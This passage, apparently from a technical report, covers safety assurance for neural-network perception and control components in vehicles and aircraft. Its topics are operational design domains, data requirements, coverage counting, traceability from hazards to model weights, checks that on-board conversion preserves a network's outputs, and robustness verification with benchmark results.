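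| Pilot's reaction time | – | 0 s |
| GPS error | – | None |

Replacing altitude with relative height shows how to translate system conditions into terms that suit the component. The vertical network compares two aircraft, so only the difference in their heights matters. If the lower aircraft climbs and the higher one descends, each at 5,000 feet a minute, they approach each other at 10,000 feet a minute. So only an aircraft less than 10,000 feet above or below could become a threat within 60 seconds.

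An earlier ODD for the same use, from the MLEAP consortium, consists of six numerical ranges without units, so a reader cannot tell whether a speed of 1,200 is in knots or feet per second. It also doesn't mention the type of aircraft, an omission that Werner and colleagues say would allow helicopters into the data. They treat any attribute missing from an ODD as having no effect on the system, an assumption that developers must later validate.

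Their own ODD has problems too. The zero reaction time comes from earlier research, but no pilot can achieve it, and in the fastest encounter a five-second delay would reduce separation by 833 feet. They also leave the distribution blank for every attribute that can vary, expecting to fill it in after collecting the data. If developers copy the distribution from their own data, the data will match the ODD perfectly, even if the aircraft meets different conditions in service. Independent traffic records would be a better source for the distribution.

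Finally, the specification should define how the component behaves outside the ODD. For example, the pedestrian braking system in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* has to reject inputs that do not resemble its training data.

### Specifying part of the behaviour

For behaviour inside the ODD, developers can at least write a partial specification, which states conditions that every correct output must meet. Shahbeigi and Hawkins credit Salay and Czarnecki with this approach. A reported pedestrian should not be five metres tall, float above the road, or move 20 metres between consecutive frames. Any output that violates one of these conditions is wrong, so testers can look for violations without labelled data. An output that meets every condition may still be wrong, because a lamp post might meet them all too.

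Developers can also use the conditions in training. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, describe turning a logical rule into a mathematical penalty that is zero only when the output obeys the rule. Training to reduce the penalty should make violations rarer, though they could still occur on new images. Shahbeigi and Hawkins note that it is hard to tell when a partial specification is sufficient, and they expect checks during operation will have to cover some of what it leaves out.

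Engineers can be much more exact when the inputs have physical meanings. The vertical collision-avoidance network receives heights, rates and times, so they could specify (to invent an example) that it must not advise a climb when the other aircraft is 300 to 1,000 feet above, both are flying level, and 10 to 20 seconds remain. This property covers every combination of values in those ranges, and a verification tool may be able to prove it. Nobody can write a similar property for a camera, because no list of pixel ranges corresponds to "a person is 20 metres ahead".

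Rueß and Burton propose deriving such properties from the safety of the whole system. Let S be the set of safe situations. Let wp(controller)(S), the "weakest precondition", be the set of all perception outputs that lead the control software to keep the car in S. The perception component then has to satisfy

perception(x) ∈ wp(controller)(S) for every x in S

Suppose a car needs 30 metres to stop and its software brakes when the reported distance falls below 40 metres. When a person is 30 metres away, the component must report less than 40, so any overestimate must be under 10 metres. This tolerance comes from the brakes and the software, whatever accuracy the network achieves. Rueß and Burton say that these ideas still need development and testing on real systems. A camera adds a further obstacle because x is a situation on the road and the network receives only an image of it.

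### Human performance as the standard

A specification can also require a network to cope with whatever people can cope with. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, tried this for deciding whether an image contains a car. They used a checklist of computer-vision hazards to choose eight ways of altering an image, including frost, blur, brightness and noise. About 2,000 online participants saw images for 200 milliseconds each and answered "car" or "not car". The participants gave 80,000 answers on the main set of photographs, half for altered images and half for originals.

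Hu and colleagues measured each alteration by its visual change, Δv, which runs from 0 (no visible harm to the image) to 1. They then looked for the point at which people's performance dropped significantly. For frost, people remained as accurate as before up to a Δv of 0.84, and they kept giving the same answers up to 0.91. This produced two requirements:

- When Δv is at most 0.84, the network must be at least as accurate on frosted images as on the originals.
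- When Δv is at most 0.91, the network must keep its original answer as often as it does for barely altered images. (Testers can check this without labels.)

None of the 13 networks tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, but the statistical test was very demanding. ResNet50, a widely used network, was right on 99.5% of the original images and lost less than half a percentage point under noise. Given how much the results varied between samples, to pass it would have had to score a full percentage point higher on the noisy images than on the clean ones, which is impossible from 99.5%. Some of the other failures were real. One network's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 91.3% when the contrast changed.

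The accuracy requirement is also relative, comparing accuracy on altered images with accuracy on the originals. In a small example from Hu and colleagues, a network passes despite getting only a third of the original images and a third of the brightened ones right. Developers would need to add an absolute limit on errors. They would also need new experiments for each task and type of image, since the frost threshold was 0.84 for ordinary photographs but 0.61 for a set of very small, blurry ones. Drivers can look at most things for more than a fifth of a second, so a network that matched the participants might still do worse than a driver.

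### Turning requirements into data requirements

Once the team knows what the component must do, it can say what data it needs. Hawkins and colleagues ask for four kinds of data requirement:

- Relevance: the data must match the intended use. For a car, images should come from a camera mounted where the car's own camera will be, which rules out aerial views.
- Completeness: the data must cover the stated conditions. The team might ask for images in sunlight, under cloud, on rural roads with headlights, and under street lighting.
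- Accuracy: the labels must be right, which requires a rule for awkward cases. If the detector must place pedestrians within 50 centimetres, labellers could record the part of the body closest to the roadway.
- Balance: the data must contain suitable proportions of each kind of case. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a DeepMind model for predicting kidney failure, whose training data was 93.6% male although doctors would use it for both sexes.

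How labellers settle disagreements can greatly affect a model's error rate. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of retinal images in which three specialists first settled labels by majority vote and then resolved their differences case by case. With the new labels, the same model made 30% fewer errors.

A balanced test set can also give a misleading estimate of how often the component will fail in service. Suppose a detector misses 1% of people in clear weather and 10% in fog. A test set with equal numbers of clear and foggy images gives an error rate of 5.5%. If only 2% of driving takes place in fog, the rate on the road is about 1.2%. The balanced set is better for finding the weakness in fog. To predict the overall rate, the team has to weight the results by how common each condition is, which it can do only if the ODD includes those frequencies.

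### Counting coverage

To check completeness, developers can divide the ODD into combinations of conditions, called cells, and count how many contain data. Take three kinds of weather (clear, rain, fog), two kinds of light (day, night) and two distances (near, far). This gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 cells. Suppose the team has no images of fog at night, near or far, and none of nearby people in rain at night. Its coverage depends on how it counts:

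| What the team counts | Covered | Total | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single conditions | 7 | 7 | 100% |
| Pairs of conditions | 15 | 16 | 94% |
| Full combinations | 9 | 12 | 75% |

In a safety case, the claim "the data covers fog and night" could be true even if the team has never tested the detector in fog at night.

The number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. Hawkins and colleagues describe a classifier for 43 road signs, with 7 times of day, 7 kinds of weather and 8 levels of occlusion (how much of the sign is out of view). That gives 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations, and 20 images of each would require 337,120 images. Rueß and Burton observe that n yes-or-no features produce 2ⁿ combinations, which is over a billion for 30 features.

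Counting pairs takes much less effort but can miss the cases that matter. Rueß and Burton mention a fatal crash in autonomous mode that involved a rare combination of four factors: a white truck, a brightly lit sky, and the truck's height and angle relative to the car. Data that covered every pair of these factors might not include an image with all four. Hawkins and colleagues accept that full coverage is impossible for most practical systems, and ask developers to identify the gaps and explain why they do not undermine safety.

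### Why representativeness is hard to prove

A cell may contain data and still give a poor picture of reality. If all the images of rain at night come from one street on one evening, the cell counts as covered, but the network has seen very little of what rain at night can look like. The team also wants the data to be representative, meaning that its important characteristics occur in similar proportions to the real world. The basic problem, according to Delseny and colleagues, is that nobody can demonstrate that a sample represents the real distribution without knowing that distribution.

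Statisticians can at least compare a sample of ages and blood pressures with what they know about the population. They can also use stratified sampling, which divides the population into groups and draws from each at random. Images are harder because a single pixel, unlike an age or a blood pressure, has no meaning on its own. Delseny and colleagues think stratified sampling could work for a collection of nearly 90,000 mammograms, since technicians took them under controlled conditions, they all showed the same part of the body, and they differed mainly for known reasons such as age, genetics and body size. They consider a similar approach futile for video from an open environment unless the developers severely restrict the operational design domain (ODD).

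They do think developers can detect some failures of representativeness, for example by checking whether new images fall outside the range of the training data. Such checks can disprove the claim that a dataset is representative but cannot prove it, so a safety case should state the claim as an assumption and include the attempts to disprove it.

The same working group could not agree on whether both the training data and the test data need to be representative, or only the test data. Relaxing the rule for training data would let developers include many more rare and dangerous cases. But Delseny and colleagues warn that they might then discover weaknesses in the training data late, and would lose one level of checking.

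### Behaviour that nobody specified

Even a careful specification with good data usually leaves room for many different networks. In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google called this underspecification. They trained sets of networks that differed only in the random numbers used during training. The networks in a set scored almost the same on ordinary test images, but their scores differed much more on images with blur and other distortions. The training data and the test score had not determined how the networks should behave on distorted images, so their behavior there depended on the random numbers used in training.

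The later results from Hu and colleagues show how large such differences can be, although the networks' developers had also used different training methods. Two of the networks were each right on 99.36% of the original images. After changes in contrast that people could tolerate, one was right on 97.1% and the other on 91.3%, so the second made three times as many errors. A team that had specified only accuracy on ordinary images would have had no reason to prefer either network.

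Developers can use this effect to find gaps in a specification. They train several networks on the same data with different random seeds, run them all on a large collection of unlabelled images, and look at the ones on which the networks disagree. At least one network must be wrong about each of these images, and a person can decide what the right answer is and whether the requirements already imply it. This method will not reveal mistakes that all the networks have learned. To find those, testers need to change one thing in the input at a time and see whether the output changes when it shouldn't.

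If most pedestrians in the training images are on zebra crossings, the network might learn to rely on the stripes and miss people who cross elsewhere. Testers could digitally remove the stripes from some images and compare detection rates with and without them. A lower rate without the stripes would show that the network had learned this reliance in training.

Hawkins and colleagues require developers to write new safety requirements for any emergent behaviour that could contribute to a hazard. Here, the team could require the detector to detect people equally often on and off crossings, add a matching data requirement, and retrain the network. If the team cannot fix the problem, it can restrict the ODD or have another part of the system handle the failure. Some emergent behaviour is harmless, such as detecting people beyond the required 40 metres, and the team can accept it after recording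 why.

Delseny and colleagues ask how to identify the behaviour that training adds and when to stop revising the specification in response, and they leave both questions open. New training can also add behaviour, so the team has to repeat these checks on the version it intends to freeze.

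## Tracing hazards, data and weights

A team that keeps revising its network soon has several versions of the data, the network and the test results. Traceability is the record of what belongs with what. Engineers use the word for three kinds of record, which support different claims:

- Requirement traceability links each hazard to requirements, and each requirement to the part of the product that implements it and the test that checks it. It supports the claim that the component does everything it should and nothing else.
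- Provenance links a particular model file to the data, settings and earlier models it came from. It supports the claim that the evidence in the safety case is about the model in the vehicle.
- Operational records link an event in service to the software version, inputs and outputs at that moment. They support the claim that the assumptions in the safety case still hold.

A component can have perfect provenance and still be dangerous. If a team trains it on the wrong images, careful records let anyone identify those images but don't make the component safe.

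Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA wants operational records for monitoring safe use, for the developer's continuing safety assessment, and for accident investigation. These records are most useful when they are linked to the design records. In *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (Antoniol, Cleland-Huang and colleagues, 2017), a collection of short research papers, Michael Vierhauser and co-authors observe that monitoring tools mostly detect requirement violations and give little help in diagnosing them. They propose linking operational events to the requirements, source code and configuration files behind them.

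Trace links take a lot of work to maintain, but there is experimental evidence that they help with conventional software. In the same collection, Patrick Mäder describes an experiment in which 71 people made changes to existing programs, half of them with trace links and half without. With the links, they worked 24% faster on average and produced 50% more correct solutions. The links in that experiment pointed to code that a programmer could read.

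### Where a trace should end

Markus Borg, Cristofer Englund and Boris Durán, also writing in that collection, suggest three places where the link from a safety requirement could end when it leads to a neural network with hundreds of millions of weights: a "safety cage" around the network, a model of its inner workings that people can interpret, or the training examples. *Explainability First! Cousteauing the Depths of Neural Networks to Argue Safety* (Borg, 2019) lists five: the code that calls the machine-learning library, the model, its architecture, its weights, and specific training examples. Borg does not choose between them and expects that a safety case might need several.

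Tracing a hazard to only the calling code, the training examples or the weights is not enough. A link to the calling code would look the same if nobody had trained the network. Training examples show what the team tried to teach, which may differ from what the network learned. The weights and architecture together determine the network's behaviour, but nobody can read that behaviour from them.

Aravantinos and Diehl (2018), in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, go through the documents of a conventional software project and look for a counterpart to each:

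| Conventional software | Deep learning |
|---|---|
| System requirements and high-level software requirements | The same |
| Low-level requirements and software architecture | Training data, network architecture and learning configuration, taken together |
| Source code | Hand-written code for the network's structure, plus the weights |
| Executable code | The same |
| High-level tests | Validation and test data, without expecting every case to pass |
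| Low-level tests | None |

The low-level requirements in the second row are the ones concrete enough to program. Aravantinos and Diehl argue that these generally cannot exist for the tasks people give to neural networks, because engineers who could break a task into such small pieces would program the pieces directly. The training software instead needs the data, the architecture and the "learning configuration", which covers everything else that affects training, including the loss function (which scores how wrong an answer is), the random seeds, and the software and hardware versions.

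Aravantinos and Diehl also propose three new items. The first is a domain coverage model, which sits between the high-level requirements and the data. A requirement to recognise obstacles "in urban context" applies equally to every image in an urban dataset, so linking them all to it does not justify any particular one. The domain coverage model divides "urban" into entries such as one-way streets and roundabouts, and each image links to its own entry. An entry is probably too broad if it has too many images and too narrow if it has too few, but they do not specify an upper limit.

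The other two additions are a metric, which is a single measure of the network's quality, and a "trial-and-error trace", which links each version of the network to the one before it. The trace includes the metric values, so a reviewer can check that each change was an improvement. This is meant to let reviewers understand the engineers' decisions even when they cannot understand the network.

Aravantinos and Diehl admit that a developer could cheat by delivering only the last version and claiming it was the first attempt. A full history might also reveal trade secrets to customers. The safety conference SAFECOMP rejected the paper in 2019, and its reviews are in the paper's appendix. One reviewer praised the version history but objected that the domain coverage model gives no confidence that the trained network will meet its requirements. The objection is correct, and it applies to any link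 that ends at the data. A single metric can also hide dangerous failures, so recording the result for every safety requirement would be safer.

### One complete row

The pedestrian detector from the previous section can show what a full trace looks like. All the details here are invented.

| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazard H-07 | The car does not brake for a person in its path. |
| Safety requirement SR-12 | On roads with a limit of 50 km/h, the car brakes in time for any person on the carriageway. |
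| Component requirement CR-31 | The detector reports each person 10 to 40 metres ahead in at least 10 of any 15 consecutive frames, and falls short in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters. (The stated light, rain and visibility apply.) |
| Data requirement DR-58 | Images come from the production camera position, cover the stated conditions, and have labels that follow rule L-3. |
| Dataset version | Release 4.2, with separate hashes for the training, validation and test sets |
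| Training configuration TC-103 | Architecture, loss function, random seed 17, software and hardware versions, no pre-trained parent model |
| Trained model | Hash 9c41…e7 |
| On-board model | Hash 52d0…1b, 16-bit integer format, with converter version and compiler settings |
| Test result TR-240 | On the car's own computer with test set 4.2: 2 failures in 6,500 independent encounters, so with 95% confidence the rate is below 0.97 in 1,000 |

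A hash is a short string that a program calculates from the contents of a file. Changing even one weight produces a different hash, so an assessor can check that the file in the car is the one the team tested. A reviewer can follow the row down from a hazard to the evidence about it, or up from a failed test to the harm the failure could cause. A real project would have many rows, and many items would appear in more than one.

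Airbus Helicopters and the French research centre ONERA have built much of such a chain. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche et al., 2026) describes a network that estimates take-off weight, which helicopters have no sensor to measure. The network receives 14 flight parameters, such as speed and engine power, at 25 moments. One requirement is that its average error stays below 3% of the maximum take-off weight. The error was 1.9% on test data that the team had kept out of training.

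The team stores the weights in a parameter file, separate from the program code. This lets the team retrain the network without reassessing the evidence about the code, provided that the code works safely with any weights it might load. The team therefore limits the size of the weights and checks each new file against the limits. When the on-board computer starts, it calculates a checksum (similar to a hash but simpler) to confirm that the file is intact.

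### Changing the labelling rule

Suppose rule L-3 required labellers to mark anyone with a bicycle as a "cyclist", a category that CR-31 does not count. A reviewer points out that this includes people pushing their bicycles on foot. The team changes the rule so that anyone on foot counts as a person, and then works through the row.

The hazard, the safety requirement and the component requirement do not need to change, because they have always used the word "person". The data requirement needs a new version, and the team has to measure coverage again, because the data may include hardly any images of people pushing bicycles at night. Labellers must correct the affected images in all three sets, and someone must check their work. The images have not changed, so the records of camera position and weather are still valid.

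The old test result is no longer valid, even for the old network, because the right answers have changed. If the new rule adds 120 encounters with people pushing bicycles and the network fails in 30 of them, the total becomes 32 failures in 6,620 encounters, or 4.8 in 1,000, nearly five times the limit.

So the team retrains the network, which gives it a new hash, and results for the old hash no longer apply. The team has to repeat the tests of accuracy and robustness, any analysis of explanations, and the comparison between the trained and on-board models. If a run-time monitor learned what normal images look like from the same training data, the team must check the monitor too. Evidence for the program code and compiler can still be used if the weights are in a separate file. The timing measurements may also remain valid, since a network with the same architecture does the same amount of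 arithmetic.

If the reviewer found the problem in test images that the developers have now seen, the team should collect new images of people pushing bicycles for the final test.

If the old network had passed with the corrected test labels, the team could have kept it and avoided the retraining. The trace only identifies the evidence that a change might affect, so an engineer still has to decide what to repeat and must justify whatever the team reuses.

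### Why no link reaches the weights

The trained model appears in the trace row as a single item, with no links to anything inside it. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides from SAE International and EUROCAE about their planned joint aviation standard, lists this among the gaps in current certification: the low-level design the machine develops "is not directly traceable to functional needs".

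Requirements are hard to trace to weights because each requirement depends on many weights, which can each affect many other requirements. Changing one weight slightly might alter the network's response to people, lamp posts and shadows. A grid of requirements against weights would not help, because an engineer would have to mark almost every square.

Structural coverage fails for a related reason. Imagine that a conventional program for the mobile robot contains these two lines:

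```
if distance < stopping_distance: stop = True
if serial_number == 4471: stop = False
```

Tests based on the requirements would exercise the first line fully but probably never make the second condition true. The coverage report would flag the untested branch, and an engineer looking for the requirement behind it would find none. A network could have an equally dangerous flaw, such as failing to detect people with red umbrellas. But any one test runs the whole network, so the report would show 100% coverage and the flaw would remain.

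Aravantinos and Diehl considered linking each weight to the training examples that influenced it most. Software can create these links automatically, but they rejected the idea because a reviewer who followed a link would still not understand what the weight does.

### Neuron coverage

Researchers have tried to make coverage informative again by looking at the outputs of individual units, or neurons. In the simplest version, a neuron counts as covered if at least one test pushes its output above a threshold t:

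coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds t in at least one test) / (all neurons)

Different tests activate different neurons, so one test does not give 100% neuron coverage. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) surveys later versions of this metric, which count groups of neurons in a layer or paths through several layers.

NLC, a leading measure from 2023, replaces the threshold with the spread of the neurons' outputs and the correlations between them. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding tests can lower this score. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100, but adding two more tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5. NLC's designers avoid this by ignoring any test that would lower the score, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. When Kim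 and colleagues shuffled the same images 20 times, the score varied by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so a team cannot use it to decide when to stop testing.

*Antidote or Placebo* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested several coverage measures on language models. Inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with added noise, which suggests that the measures were mostly responding to novelty. The measures were better at detecting variety, tracking input diversity in 26 of 33 configurations and category balance in 30. A perception team might reasonably use neuron coverage to check whether its test images are too similar, but it would have to confirm that the result holds for its own network.

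A more basic problem with using these measures in place of structural coverage is that engineers can't investigate an uncovered neuron as they would an uncovered branch unless someone knows what the neuron is for.

### Links through concepts

Other methods try to identify what neurons respond to. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes a tool that uses a second model, trained on both images and text, to match a network's neurons with concepts. An engineer can type in a concept and search for neurons that respond to it. The tool can also find neurons that respond to misleading patterns, along with the associated training images. For the pedestrian detector, this might connect a neuron for zebra-crossing stripes to the training images from which the network learned to rely on them. The tool comes closest so far to tracing a requirement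 through the network to the data.

*Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025) also uses vision-language models. It expresses rules in terms of concepts and checks statistically how well a network follows them, which can help locate faults.

The concept labels can be wrong, however. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined a neuron in ResNet-18, a small image classifier. The images that activated it most suggested two concepts, "curly dense coat" and "small round beards". When they tested these labels, the activation rate was 0.98 for the first and 0.26 for the second. A team that uses such labels in a safety case should therefore test each one.

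Even if a neuron is correctly labelled as responding to wheels, the label does not show that the detector handles wheelchair users properly, or that nothing irrelevant affects its answer. For now, concept links are better suited to debugging than to assurance. The safety case should state that requirement traceability stops at the model, and rely on test results and an analysis of possible failures for what lies inside.

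### Where the records break

Some traces fail for organisational reasons. According to *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (2026), model developers often do not receive the system's requirements or learn its context, because their organisations do not treat the model as a software component. If the developers of the pedestrian detector received only a target of 94% precision, no later paperwork could show that they had designed it to meet CR-31.

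Another common problem is that nobody can repeat the training. Recording the random seed helps but may not be enough, because computers round as they calculate, so the order of operations can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Processors that work in parallel may add numbers in a different order on each run, and training can magnify the small differences into a noticeably different network.

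A team can still certify a network that it cannot reproduce, as long as it keeps the file and tests that exact file. But the team will find the effect of a change harder to judge. If the detector improves after the new labelling rule, the cause could be the labels or a luckier training run. To tell which, the team would need to train several networks with each set of labels and compare the two groups.

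Pre-trained models cause a different gap in traceability. Developers often adapt a network that someone else trained for another purpose. Aravantinos and Diehl leave this case open because the earlier training has no connection to the final requirements. The team may not even know which data the original developers used.

Provenance systems can fill part of this gap. *Attestream* (2026) describes a ledger in which developers register each model's hash, the data delivery it came from, and its parent model, so that anyone can trace its ancestry. But a hash cannot prove that the developer used the registered data. *Atlas* (2025) describes software that monitors data processing and training as they happen and signs a record of each step, including the hash of the previous record. This makes false entries harder to create, but the records still do not show whether the data was good. Neither system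 helps with a model whose original developers kept no records.

Test data can also leak into training. Consecutive frames from a car's camera are almost identical, so a team that splits its frames at random between training and test sets will train on one frame and test on its neighbour. The network can then score well by memorising the scene. To prevent this, the team can record which drive each frame came from and keep all frames from one drive in the same set. A pre-trained model's training data may also include the test images. If that data is unknown, the safest test images are ones the team took after the model's release.

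### The trained network and the one on board

After converting a network for the vehicle's computer, developers can either repeat every test there or show that the conversion has not changed the outputs enough to matter. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for the second option, using an earlier version of the helicopter weight estimator.

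The method treats the distance between the measured performance and the requirement as a budget. Suppose the worst error of the trained network is M, the requirement allows R, and the on-board network never differs from the trained one by more than ε. The on-board network is sure to meet the requirement if

M + ε ≤ R

The estimator's worst error was 0.55 on a normalised scale, and the limit was 1.0, which left room for a difference of about 0.44. Other requirements were much tighter. R², the share of the variation in weight that the network explains, had to be at least 0.83 and was 0.841, which left room for a difference of only 0.008. The on-board network has to satisfy every requirement, so 0.008 became the limit for the whole conversion.

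| Number format | Largest difference from the trained network | Within 0.008? |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point, on the avionics computer | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit integer | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point (FP16) | 0.003 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point (bfloat16) | 0.02 | No |
| 12-bit integer | 0.02 | No |

The reduced formats ran on an ordinary server. FP16 and bfloat16 take up the same space, but bfloat16 stores each number less precisely, so a reviewer could not judge whether the conversion was acceptable from a trace row listing only "16-bit floating point".

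For the 2026 version, the Airbus and ONERA team set a stricter rule that the on-board output had to match the trained network's bit for bit. Eight of nine builds passed. In the ninth, the compiler had combined multiplications and additions into single operations, which round the result once instead of twice. Turning on the compiler's strict arithmetic setting fixed the mismatch.

The team checked for identical outputs only on its test set. The 2025 paper had warned that a test set might be neither sufficient nor appropriate for checking an implementation, because developers choose it to measure accuracy and it may miss the inputs where rounding errors are largest. The paper suggests sampling inputs specifically for this check and setting a limit on the probability that the outputs differ by more than ε.

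## Showing robustness to changed inputs

Converting a network for the on-board computer changes its arithmetic but not its inputs. The inputs also change on the road, when fog forms, dirt collects on the lens, part of the sensor fails or, occasionally, someone puts a sticker on a sign. Developers can show robustness to such changes, within a stated range, by proof or by testing.

### Local robustness

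Most of the proofs concern a narrow property called local robustness. Take an input x, such as a photograph of a stop sign, and a network f that classifies it. The network is locally robust at x, for a distance ε, if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change to any single number in the input. A colour image has three numbers per pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 255, so ε = 2/255 lets each number move up or down by as much as two steps, independently of the others. Few people would notice the difference. But an image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and each can take five values, which makes 5 to the power of 150,528 variants. No test campaign could test them all, so a claim about every variant needs a proof.

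ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), a standard on proving robustness, distinguishes local robustness, which holds around a given input, from global robustness, which holds over all possible inputs. Local properties are easier to specify, but a guarantee around one test image does not extend to any other image.

Fog, blur and sensor faults can change the values of thousands of pixels at once by much more than a small ε, in a pattern that comes from physics or electronics. Fog hides distant objects more than near ones, and a failing sensor might turn one row of the image black and leave the rest unchanged.

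A deliberate attack differs from both because somebody is looking for the worst input. Random noise on a million images may never produce the one pattern that hides a stop sign, but an attacker with a copy of the network can calculate which way to push each pixel. For natural changes, developers can reasonably ask how often they cause errors. For attacks, they need to know whether any harmful change is within the attacker's reach. (Delseny and colleagues leave cybersecurity out of their analysis altogether.)

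### Choosing the range of change

Researchers tend to use round values for ε, such as 2/255 or 8/255, which are not based on conditions on roads or runways. In a safety case, the range should come from the ODD and the hazard analysis.

A draft of part 3 of the same standard (ISO/IEC, 2025) describes two ways to find the relevant changes. Developers can work down from the intended domain, breaking it into weather, lighting and road conditions, or work up from field data, looking for kinds of change that nobody had listed. The draft recommends working down at the start of a project.

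Suppose the ODD of the stop-sign detector includes fog with a visibility of 200 metres, and the detector must find signs up to 80 metres away. A common model of fog gives the brightness that the camera records as

I = J·t + A·(1 − t), where t = e^(−3d/V)

Here J is the brightness in clear air, A the brightness of the fog, d the distance to the object and V the visibility. At 80 metres t is 0.30, so the sign keeps 30% of its contrast. At 20 metres it keeps 74%. The developers can now define the range in physical terms, from clear air down to V = 200 metres.

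The hazard analysis adds changes that the ODD does not list, such as a camera knocked out of alignment. If the car's self-check reports a fault only when the camera is more than two degrees out, the detector has to cope with any misalignment of up to two degrees.

The range of changes can also be too wide. In dense enough fog nobody could see the sign, so requiring the same answer makes no sense. In collision avoidance, two encounters that differ by one foot of height may need different advice if they fall on opposite sides of a decision boundary. ISO/IEC therefore recommends stability properties for domains where the expected behaviour is regular.

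### Interval bounds by hand

The simplest way to prove local robustness is to replace every number in the calculation with a lower and an upper limit. This tiny network has two inputs and two units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
score = h₁ − 0.5·h₂ + 0.3

ReLU(z) means max(0, z). Say that a positive score means "stop sign". At the input (0.6, 0.2), h₁ is 0.4, h₂ is 0.8 and the score is 0.3. Now let each input vary by up to 0.11:

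| Quantity | Original value | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.6 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| x₂ | 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| h₁ | 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.62 |
| h₂ | 0.8 | 0.58 | 1.02 |
| score | 0.3 | −0.03 | 0.63 |

The lower limit for the score combines the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂. At ε = 0.11 this gives 0.18 − 0.51 + 0.3 = −0.03, so intervals cannot prove that the score is positive. For any ε up to 0.2 the lower limit is 0.3 − 3ε, which is positive only when ε is below 0.10.

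Yet the score cannot actually go negative at 0.11. The smallest h₁ needs x₁ to be 0.49, while the largest h₂ needs x₁ to be 0.71, and x₁ cannot be both. Interval arithmetic forgets that the two units share an input. Both units stay above zero throughout this range, so the network simplifies to

score = 0.5·x₁ − 1.5·x₂ + 0.3

The lowest true score is therefore 0.3 − 2ε, which stays positive for every ε below 0.15. For ε between 0.10 and 0.15, the network is robust but the interval method cannot show it. In a deep network, the loss of information accumulates from layer to layer, and the limits can become too wide to be useful.

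One remedy is to split the range of x₁. The interval method gives a score of at least 0.025 when x₁ is between 0.49 and 0.60, and at least 0.08 when it is between 0.60 and 0.71. The two ranges cover every case, so these bounds prove the result at 0.11. Another remedy is to carry formulas through the network, as in the simplified score above, and convert them to numbers only at the end.

A verification tool can therefore return a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result, according to ISO/IEC. A counterexample is an actual input that breaks the property. A safety case should count inconclusive results separately, because they are evidence of neither a fault nor robustness.

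### Complete verifiers and ACAS Xu

Interval arithmetic is sound, meaning it never proves a false claim, but incomplete, meaning it can fail to prove a true one. A complete verifier can prove or disprove every claim if it has enough time and memory. It relies on each ReLU unit being either on (passing its input through) or off (giving zero). Once the verifier has assumed a state for every unit, the network is a linear formula, and standard methods can find its minimum.

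The number of combinations makes verification difficult, since 300 units have 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verifiers avoid checking most of them by using branch and bound. They calculate limits for a whole region, split it only if the limits are inconclusive, and discard each piece once they have proved the property there.

The historic test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. An experimental version uses 45 neural networks, each with 300 units in six layers. Each network takes five inputs describing an encounter between two aircraft and scores five possible turn advisories. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks and tried to prove them with Reluplex, one of the first complete verifiers that could handle networks of this size. One property requires that the network not output "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is directly ahead and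 approaching. This property applies to a whole region of encounters, not just to sampled points.

Some of those first attempts took days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property in 2026, within a limit of about two minutes each. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47, so the network violates the property in about a quarter of the combinations. An engineer would have to decide whether each counterexample matters in flight.

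### What verifiers can prove today

The competition runs all tools on rented computers of equal cost. The best tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. These are the best results on some of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Parameters in the network | Problems | Proved | Counterexamples | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
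| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 62 | 45 | 17 | 100% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 61.5% |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 80% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 80% |
| TinyImageNet (slightly larger photographs) | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 39 | 89% |
| VGG16 (full-size photographs) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 100% |

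A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG16, but their calculations are harder to bound than a series of ReLU units. Some of the VGG16 problems also allow only a single pixel to change.

The percentages also measure the tools and not the safety of the networks. The designers of several benchmarks removed the images that a simple method could already verify. On traffic signs the tools solved 80% of the problems without proving a single sign robust. (For the vision transformers the table leaves out a tool called ACT, which reported proofs for all 200 problems. The benchmark contains almost no known counterexamples, so it cannot expose a tool that claims too much, and ACT gave incorrect answers on other benchmarks.)

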